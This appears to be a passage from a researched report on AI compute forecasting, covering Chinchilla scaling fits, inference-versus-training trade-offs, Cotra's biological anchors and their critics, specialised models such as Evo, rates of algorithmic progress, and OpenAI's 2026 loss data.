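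| Training compute (FLOP) | Published fit: parameters | Tokens | Loss | Corrected fit: parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.2 billion | 75 billion | 2.30 | 2.8 billion | 60 billion | 2.31 |
| 5.76 × 10^23 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.92 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.97 |
| 10^26 | 420 billion | 39 trillion | 1.79 | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.88 |

The two fits use the same equation and largely the same experiments. At 10^21 FLOP, within the range of those experiments, their predictions are almost indistinguishable. At 10^26 FLOP, more than 30,000 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets, their predicted losses differ by 0.09. Loss falls so slowly at this scale that this gap corresponds to about a fiftyfold difference in compute. A loss of 1.88 takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP according to the published fit and 10^26 according to the corrected one. The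 corrected fit also has a floor of 1.82, so under it no amount of compute would reach the loss of 1.79 that the published fit predicts for 10^26 FLOP.

The corrected fit is uncertain too. Besiroglu and colleagues found that at 10^26 FLOP and above, the best ratio could be from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. A budget of 10^26 FLOP could therefore call for a model of between 650 billion and 2 trillion parameters. They had also left out five runs with very little text per parameter, which the equation fitted badly. Including these runs raises the loss floor to 1.89, above the loss the main fit predicts at 10^26 FLOP.

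The Chinchilla equation may have the wrong form. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative and compares the two on several sets of training runs. On one set, the Chinchilla equation's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The alternative nearly halved the error inside the range but was hardly better far outside it. When both equations were fitted to only part of the runs, however, the alternative's error far outside the range was about a sixth of Chinchilla's.

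All these constants also describe one kind of network trained on one collection of text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite DeepSeek work in which better text lowered the best ratio of tokens to parameters. A developer can fit a new law to its current methods and data and extrapolate only as far as its next model. Outsiders who rely on published constants have to extrapolate much further, from methods that are several years old.

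### Why a loss forecast is a weak forecast of abilities

A model's abilities are harder to predict than its loss. The corrected fit predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Chinchilla scored almost 12 percentage points higher on one reading test for schoolchildren but only 3 points higher on a test of guessing a passage's last word. It did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that Chinchilla's lower loss made no real difference to how often it produced toxic text.

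In 2021, 73 skilled forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%, but Chinchilla passed that mark more than a year early. A scaling law for loss could not have corrected their forecast, because it doesn't predict exam scores.

Loss can be a poor guide to particular abilities, partly because it is an average over all kinds of text. A model may get much better at algebra while its average loss barely changes, since little of the text is algebra. Long tasks also magnify small improvements. If a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 12% of its attempts. At 95% per step it will finish 36%, and at 99%, 82%. A steady improvement in each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

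Loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, according to Kaplan, but any gains from reinforcement learning (RL) come on top of that forecast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Reasoning models are trained to write out long chains of thought before they answer. According to OpenAI's post, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), this often improves the answer but does not lower the model's perplexity, which is calculated from loss.

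The extra progress from RL has been uneven as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures of ability. On three, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reward good ones. On the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, Epoch AI found no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

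RL also has some regularities. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 improved log-linearly over thousands of training steps, meaning that each doubling of the steps added roughly the same number of points. But such a curve describes one model's scores on the sort of problems it trained on. It does not give a general relationship between RL compute and ability like the one the Chinchilla equation gives between pretraining compute and loss.

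Some researchers still treat loss as the central measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes the many techniques applied after pretraining as mostly ways of harnessing intelligence that pretraining has already produced. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks real-world performance. Both may be right about the general direction, but forecasting danger requires knowing which abilities will appear at which loss. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on OpenAI's chart, said nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

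### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

A developer can also improve results without any further training, by letting a model use more compute on each question. The model can reason for longer, try many answers and keep the best, or search through possible moves as a chess program does. Used in this way, a smaller model can match one that took more compute to train. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, published in 2023, estimated the size of the exchange for different kinds of task:

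| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, unless they need specific facts or very narrow skills | 1–2 orders of magnitude | About 1 |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 2–3 | About 2 |
| Tasks where checking an answer is cheap and the model can make many attempts at once | 5–6 | 3–4 |

Epoch AI had seen the largest savings in training compute only in programming problems and formal mathematical proofs. When answers are hard to check, trying many of them saves at most about one order of magnitude. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, could save that much by using about 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute. Methods can also interfere with each other, so Epoch AI expected combinations to save no more than 2–3 orders of magnitude in most cases.

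Training a model with less compute and making up the difference with more inference saves compute overall only if the model answers few enough questions. On a model with 500 billion active parameters, answering a question with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10^16 FLOP. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 and compensates with 30 times as much inference. The developer saves 9 × 10^25 FLOP on training but uses about 3 × 10^17 more on each question, which cancels the saving after about 300 million questions. A company with a billion users would soon reach that number. A laboratory with a million hard research problems would still save a great deal of compute, as would an attacker who needed the model for a single project. A limit on training compute is therefore weakest against small-scale uses, including some dangerous ones.

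Companies with many customers train a smaller model on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio implies, because a small model is cheaper to run. This is called overtraining. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,875 per parameter. By the corrected fit, a 34-billion-parameter model could have reached the same loss with 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 7.2 × 10^23. Meta thus used about 5.5 times the necessary training compute to get a model that takes about a quarter of the compute to run. This estimate is rough, since Meta's text was different and the fit did not cover such extreme ratios. Epoch AI estimates that overtraining can cut inference compute by at most a factor of about 5, in exchange for about 16 times as much training compute.

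Epoch AI made its estimates before reasoning models existed, but newer data fit them fairly well. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared published results for models with different amounts of training compute. To reach 70% on GPQA-diamond, a set of very hard science questions, models needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300 when trained with a tenth of the compute. Ruiloba Portilla gives the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts imply a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The increase in FLOP is probably smaller, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, FLOP increase by a factor of between 4 and 5.

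Extra inference can replace training compute only to a limited extent. Ruiloba Portilla found that, for models released in each half-year, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, though on most tests that number has risen over time. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. These comparisons mix models from different developers and dates, so better methods may explain some of the advantage. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which allow a cleaner comparison. The bigger one took about nine times as much compute to train. On a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. On the hardest tasks, extra inference seems to be a poor substitute for training, except where the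 model can easily check its answers and keep trying.

Inference can also produce training data. A developer can let a model reason at length, keep its best answers and train the next model on them, so that the new model reaches similar answers with less reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that repeating this could produce far stronger models without larger pretraining runs. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for this cycle exist, since developers now build models that are cheap to run, but public data do not show whether any company has made it work.

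## Estimates of the compute needed for human-level and specialised AI

Developers can use a scaling law to predict the loss a model will reach with a given amount of compute, but not the loss at which a model could do every mental task a skilled person can, a level usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Since no such system existed to measure, most forecasters used the human brain as a comparison.

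### How much computing the brain does

Much of the later debate starts from two studies that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, published in 2020. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain if it already had the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods.

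The method Carlsmith trusted most counts signals between neurons. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter companion piece, gives the arithmetic. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals crossing synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Modelling whether each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range across all neurons. Carlsmith thinks the compute needed to model learning probably falls within this range too, and that the brain's slower chemical signals add little.

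The other methods give ranges that mostly overlap with this one:

| Method | Starting point | Estimate for the whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting signals | Neurons, synapses and firing rates | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scaling up from the retina | An early estimate of the work of detecting edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scaling up from the retina | Neural networks that predict how retinal cells fire | 10^16 to 10^20 |
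| Scaling up from the visual cortex | A program that classifies images | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy limit | The brain's 20 watts and the least energy needed to erase a bit | Up to about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Traffic inside the brain compared with traffic inside supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The visual cortex estimate shows how rough these figures are. An efficient image classifier uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. In the middle case, Carlsmith supposes that the task uses between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain, and that doing it as well as a person would take 100 times more computation than the classifier uses. Scaling up to the whole brain then gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls the two assumptions "very made-up". The energy limit isn't a strict ceiling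 either, because the brain may not necessarily work through operations like a computer's.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. A single H100 GPU peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s. These are estimates of how much compute would be enough, and the minimum could be much lower.

Running a system once takes much less compute than training it. ResNet-152, an older image classifier, uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture, and training it took about a billion times as much.

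### From the brain to a training run

The other study, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), estimated the training compute for "transformative" AI, meaning a model whose many copies would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its figures all assume the algorithms of 2020 and come from six comparisons with biology, the anchors of the title.

The simplest anchor is a human lifetime. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and takes about 10^9 seconds (32 years) to reach its most productive age, then:

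10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

OpenAI used about twenty times as much compute for GPT-4. Cotra thought the raw estimate was far too low and multiplied it by about 1,000, a factor she chose "somewhat arbitrarily". Models need much more experience than people. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, or around 100 lifetimes of 32 years, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, practised for more than 10,000 such lifetimes. Babies are also born with some knowledge from evolution, such as what a face looks like. By the measures Cotra cites, engineered copies of things in nature typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as the originals.

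The factor of 1,000 raises the median to 10^27 FLOP. Cotra then reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have built the system already, since AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost only about $1 million. She ruled out values below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the anchor's probability and moved its median to 10^28, ten thousand times the original estimate.

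Three more anchors use the brain's speed instead of its lifetime total. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run at about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central figure for the brain, because human designs seemed less efficient than nature's. A neural network of 2020 running at that speed would have roughly 3 × 10^14 parameters. The training compute is then:

training compute = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

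F is the FLOP the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it needs to take in as much information as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and 1,700 × P^0.8 is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for running a business.

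With 3 × 10^14 parameters, the formula gives 6.5 × 10^14 examples. If each lasts 32 seconds, the total is 10^16 × 32 × 6.5 × 10^14, or about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Cotra's full calculation uses ranges for the inputs instead of single values, and its median for similar horizons is 10^31 FLOP. Lengthening the horizon from 32 seconds to a year multiplies the requirement by a million. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

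The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and a long horizon but assumes far fewer parameters, about one for each byte of human DNA (750 million). Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. The evolution anchor adds up all the computation nervous systems have done since they first appeared. Most animals at any time have been tiny, so Cotra took the nematode worm as typical. With about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each performing 10^4 FLOP/s, the total over 10^16 seconds is 10^41 FLOP. Simulating the animals' bodies and surroundings would take additional compute.

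| Anchor | Main assumption and its spread | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1,000 times a lifetime's computing, with a standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, give or take 3 orders of magnitude; 1 to 32 years per example | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
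| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per example | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computing by nervous systems, with a standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | – | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights using her own judgement. She combined them with forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress to estimate when someone could afford the training. According to Epoch AI's summary, this gave a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

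### Why real tasks might need more than text prediction

Cotra put most weight on anchors far above the lifetime figure, largely because she doubted that training on short tasks would be enough. She argued that a model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person to transform the economy. Ordinary training is far less efficient than that, so developers might have to train models specifically to learn. Evolution selected animals for that ability over generations lasting months or years, and developers might need examples of similar length to see which of two models learns better.

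She also listed ways around the problem. People can reward a good move before its consequences are known, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning, string many together, and then train on the conclusions. Some skills learned on short tasks also carry over to long ones by themselves. OpenAI's Dota 2 program trained with a horizon of about two minutes, but it played games of about 20 minutes at a high level because its quick fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

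The savings from these shortcuts depend on the mix of examples. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction of the training goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of what remains goes to tasks of the next length, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. The longer horizon is about 150,000 times the shorter one, and the compute rises in proportion. Nobody in 2020 had evidence that could settle which fraction was closer to the truth.

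Developers have since taken several of the shortcuts. They pretrain on the next token, then use reinforcement learning on longer problems, and reasoning models string short steps together. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, argues that the short-horizon anchor is now "ruled out" because METR's tests show models completing tasks that take people hours. This seems to confuse Cotra's horizon, which is the length of the examples needed in training, with the length of the tasks a model can do afterwards, which is what METR measures. If models trained mostly on short examples can complete such tasks, the short-horizon anchor looks more likely.

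### Whether biology tells us anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects using comparisons with biology to forecast human-level AI. His 2021 fictional dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second, and predicted that by about 2010 supercomputers would reach that speed and AI would reach human ability. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

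According to Yudkowsky, when AGI arrives depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first of these but not the other two. The brain is a single data point from a very different process. It also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody concludes from this that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Yudkowsky thinks that forecasts based on the brain's computation are no better, and seem more reasonable only because people know less about how brains use computation than about how they use power.

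Yudkowsky also denies that such estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. He argues that somebody would need to repeat evolution only if they had no idea how to design a mind, so any new idea reduces the compute required. Cotra's model accounts for better algorithms by halving the requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky objects that this rate, applied to the past, implies that researchers using only the methods of 2006 could have built a program to play Go at professional level with 8 to 16 times as much compute as DeepMind's AlphaGo used.

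Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions about the path to transformative AI that Cotra had expressly avoided. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the weaknesses critics had found but defended the method as a way of setting bounds. He argued that if brute-force training would work with a certain amount of compute, cleverer methods can only bring the date forward.

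If the anchors are read as an upper bound, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky also expects the true requirement to be lower. But an upper bound is of limited use to anyone who wants to prevent a dangerous system by restricting compute. They need to know the minimum compute that would be enough to build one, which the anchors don't provide.

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, thinks running a human-level AGI could take very little compute. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) estimates the hardware needed once people know how to build one and have spent a few years making it efficient. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming graphics card of January 2023, which performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, would be enough. He treats the brain's computation as an upper limit, since software need not imitate a brain neuron by neuron.

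Byrnes's estimate is about running a system, but it implies that training could also take little compute. A program that ran on such a card at 8 × 10^13 FLOP per second and learned as efficiently as a child would reach the age of 32, or about 10^9 seconds, after about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than AlphaStar used and about a thousandth of 10^26. Nobody has such an algorithm, and Cotra saw no plausible path to one within a few years. The card may also be inadequate. Graphics cards reach their advertised speed only on large, regular blocks of multiplication, and this one has 24 gigabytes of memory, while the brain's synapses would fill about 100,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Byrnes thinks that synapse counts greatly exaggerate how much the brain stores. Very low requirements therefore depend on a discovery that may never be made, but if it were, a small cluster or even a single machine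 could be enough.

### Forecasts that rely less on biology

Other forecasters started from model size. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) assumed that scale alone would be enough and suggested 10 to 100 trillion parameters, with significant uncertainty. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, training such models would take between 10^28 and 10^30 FLOP.

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, published by Open Philanthropy in 2023, kept a very high requirement of about 10^36 FLOP for AI able to do every cognitive task, but assumed that AI able to do a fifth of those tasks would need about 10,000 times less compute. AI would therefore affect the economy well before AGI, and would begin to speed up the research needed to reach it. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, adding this feedback to Cotra's framework moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

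Also in 2023, Epoch AI proposed what it called the direct approach, which makes no use of the brain. Suppose a model could write scientific papers that no judge could distinguish from a scientist's. It could then presumably do the thinking that goes into them. The gap between a model's loss and the loss floor measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP has a gap of 0.063. An ideal judge who wants to be sure at odds of 100 to 1 needs ln(100), or 4.6, units of evidence:

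4.6 ÷ 0.063 ≈ 73 tokens

The gap shrinks slowly as compute grows. By the same fit, keeping an ideal judge in doubt for 1,000 tokens would take about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, and 10,000 tokens, about the length of a research paper, would take 10^38. Real judges are much less perceptive, so Epoch AI adjusts the figure downwards. A model could also be very useful while remaining easy to recognise, so the method gives an upper bound, like the anchors. The result is also very sensitive to the scaling law. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published, 1,000 tokens would take 5 × 10^34 FLOP, more than 200 times as much.

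The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, starts from what models can already do. It extrapolates METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and accounts for research speeding up as AI does more of it. The group sets the required capability as a task length, then uses the extrapolation to estimate the compute needed to reach it. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the group guessed that AI would start seriously improving itself once it could handle tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months. This method avoids guessing how a brain compares with a computer, but it assumes that the trend in test scores will continue and that the tests resemble real research.

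### The forecasts and the models of 2026

Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, and AI systems now do part of the company's research. Every median in Cotra's table is at least a hundred times higher than 10^26 FLOP, but her figures assume the algorithms of 2020. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an estimate that better algorithms have since cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold each year. Over six years, that is a factor of about 730, so 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would be equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020. This is slightly above Cotra's lifetime anchor and more than a hundred times below her short-horizon one.

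Research-level work therefore requires far less than the 10^34 FLOP or more to which Cotra gave more than half the weight, unless algorithms have improved far faster than anyone estimates. It also doesn't require a model the size of a brain. Nesov guesses that a recent Claude model has 450 billion active parameters. If this is roughly right, the model is more than 600 times smaller than the network Cotra imagined.

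The higher anchors could still be accurate for transformative AI. Cotra was thinking of systems that would raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%, which has not happened. A model can prove theorems or write code without being able to replace people across the economy. John Crox, whose 2025 review the retrospective draws on, put newer data into Davidson's model without changing its structure. With effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) growing 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, the predicted date for AGI moved to 2030. Applied to Cotra's anchors, the same growth rate takes effective compute from about 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to 10^35 by around 2032. On this view, Cotra's estimate of the compute required may have been sound, and her main mistake was about how fast algorithms would improve.

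Yudkowsky's objection also still applies. The estimates span 17 orders of magnitude, from 10^24 for the uncorrected lifetime sum to 10^41 for evolution, so few outcomes could contradict them, and it may be a coincidence that 2026 models fall close to the lifetime anchor. He did expect a new approach to make the old calculations irrelevant, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that none has appeared, since progress has mostly come from the same methods on a larger scale.

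### Smaller and more specialised systems

These forecasts all concern general systems, but a model that does one thing well can need far less compute. Cotra estimated that a model able to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person would need about 3 × 10^9 parameters, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and training examples an hour long. By her formula, training it would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 500,000 times less than her short-horizon estimate for transformative AI. AlphaStar, which learned only StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train.

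Distillation can also give a small model some of a bigger one's skills. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. One had 7 billion parameters, and Alibaba had trained its base model on about 18 trillion tokens, which implies just under 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reported that the fine-tuned model solved 55.5% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition. GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model that probably took more than ten times as much compute to train, solved 9%. Much of the difference arose because GPT-4o was not a reasoning model, and GPT-4o had far more knowledge of other subjects. The small model's total also leaves out the compute used to train R1, but R1 had to be trained only once, and anyone can now download the small model.

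Biological models need even less compute. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained Evo to predict DNA sequences much as a language model predicts text. The first version had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion letters of DNA, which works out to roughly 10^22 FLOP. The largest version of its successor, Evo 2, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters, or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

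| System | What it does | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Evo | Predicts and writes DNA | About 10^22 |
| AlphaStar | Plays one video game | About 10^23 |
| DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model | Solves mathematics and coding problems | Just under 10^24, without R1 |
| Evo 2 | Predicts and writes DNA | About 2 × 10^24 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | General work, including research | Less than 10^26 |
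| Grok 4 | General work | About 5 × 10^26 |

In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used models from the Evo family to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The experiment shows that a model trained with perhaps a thousandth of the compute behind a frontier system, or less, can design something that replicates. It doesn't show that such a model could produce a human pathogen, because these viruses don't infect people and the work took skilled biologists and a laboratory. Someone without the biologists' skills might get some of the help they need from a general model, including one that somebody else had already trained.

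## How fast the required compute falls

Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms, so anyone comparing them with 2026 models has to guess how much algorithms have improved since. To put models from different years on one scale, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since a reference date. If a developer's methods become three times as efficient between 2025 and 2026, a model it trains in 2026 with 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 terms. The developer could instead use about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to match a 2025 model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

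### The historical rate

The usual estimate, a roughly threefold gain each year, goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI. They collected more than 200 published results for language models from 2012 to 2023. The results covered models of many sizes and gave their losses on standard collections of Wikipedia articles or newspaper text. The team then fitted versions of the Chinchilla equation with time added. In simplified form:

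L = E + A/(N × e^(aT))^α + B/(D × e^(bT))^β

T is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The two gains therefore multiply, and the compute needed to reach a given loss falls by a factor of e^(a+b) each year.

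Ho and colleagues found that this requirement halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The uncertainty compounds over time. Over five years, the requirement falls about 180-fold at the central rate, 20-fold at the slow end of the interval and 4,000-fold at the fast end.

The regression counts any reduction in loss that didn't come from more parameters or tokens as algorithmic progress, including reductions from cleaner training text. It also assumes that new methods help small models as much as large ones, which later experiments contradicted.

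### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues read earlier work as implying a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and looked for the individual improvements behind it. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. From the literature, they estimated that innovations they had not tested contributed less than another tenfold gain. Multiplied together, these gains come to less than 100-fold, under a two-hundredth of the total.

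Gundlach and colleagues found most of the rest when they trained models at several scales. LSTMs, the networks that most language models used before the Transformer, improve more slowly than Transformers as compute increases, so the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. By extrapolating to larger runs, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to Transformers.

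Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A large company working at 10^25 FLOP would then need 75% less compute for the same result, while a university group working at 10^20 would need 9% less. Five innovations like this would cut the company's requirement by a factor of about 1,000 and the university group's by a factor of about 1.6.

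Small developers may gain much less than large ones from the same papers. At small scale, efficiency rose under 100-fold in eleven years, or at most 1.5-fold a year, so the required compute took at least 20 months to halve. The threefold rate describes progress near the frontier, and applying it to a developer with a few dozen chips exaggerates how quickly that developer could reach frontier abilities. Such a developer can still gain in other ways, for instance by distilling a large model, but someone has to train that model first.

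Davidson is interested in whether AI could set off runaway progress with a fixed stock of chips. In this scenario, AI systems improve the algorithms, which makes the systems better researchers, and they then improve the algorithms further. Many models of this process depend on a number called r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. In these models, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If part of the measured efficiency gain came from ever larger training runs, r will be lower once the runs stop growing.

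How much lower depends on how companies measure the gain. Suppose a company trained its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If it would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model with its 2025 methods, the efficiency gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company would train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If matching the smaller model with the 2025 methods takes 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks the correction is small in practice, because training runs grow only a few-fold between comparisons. In this invented example, though, it lowers the growth rate by about a quarter, enough to turn an r of 1.2 into 0.9. Davidson asks companies to publish both measurements, which could settle the matter.

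### The break in OpenAI's loss data

Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, after which the leading companies published little about pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI released the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-3.5 therefore gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it about 47%.

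Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Lowering the loss by 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. Thirteen models are not many for estimating two slopes. METR's estimates of the speed-up range from fourfold to tenfold depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

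Part of the break could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, when it introduced GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. The loss per token would then rise from 0.91 to 0.96 even for a model that predicts the code as well as before. That would hide more than two years of progress at the old rate, making the years before 2026 look flatter than they were and exaggerating the break. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small.

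Ord also points out that recent models train on more code, so a test on code could overstate their general improvement. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured open models' losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and found that the three were strongly correlated. This makes Ord's objection less worrying, at least for open models.

A backlog in pretraining is the explanation that best fits what outsiders know about OpenAI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more chips than its earlier pretraining runs had needed, so it could enlarge the next runs quickly. On this account,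 ordinary human research and unused compute could explain the whole break, and gw criticises METR for leaving this possibility out of its hypotheses.

A rough calculation with Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law also suggests that the flat years are at least as odd as the steep months. Under the law, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. If training compute grew fivefold a year and algorithms improved threefold, effective compute would grow 15-fold, and a loss of 0.9 would fall by about 0.12 in a year. The slope since February 2026 is only somewhat steeper than this, while the earlier slope is far shallower and corresponds to effective compute growing 1.6-fold a year. The comparison is loose because the law comes from different text and much older models.

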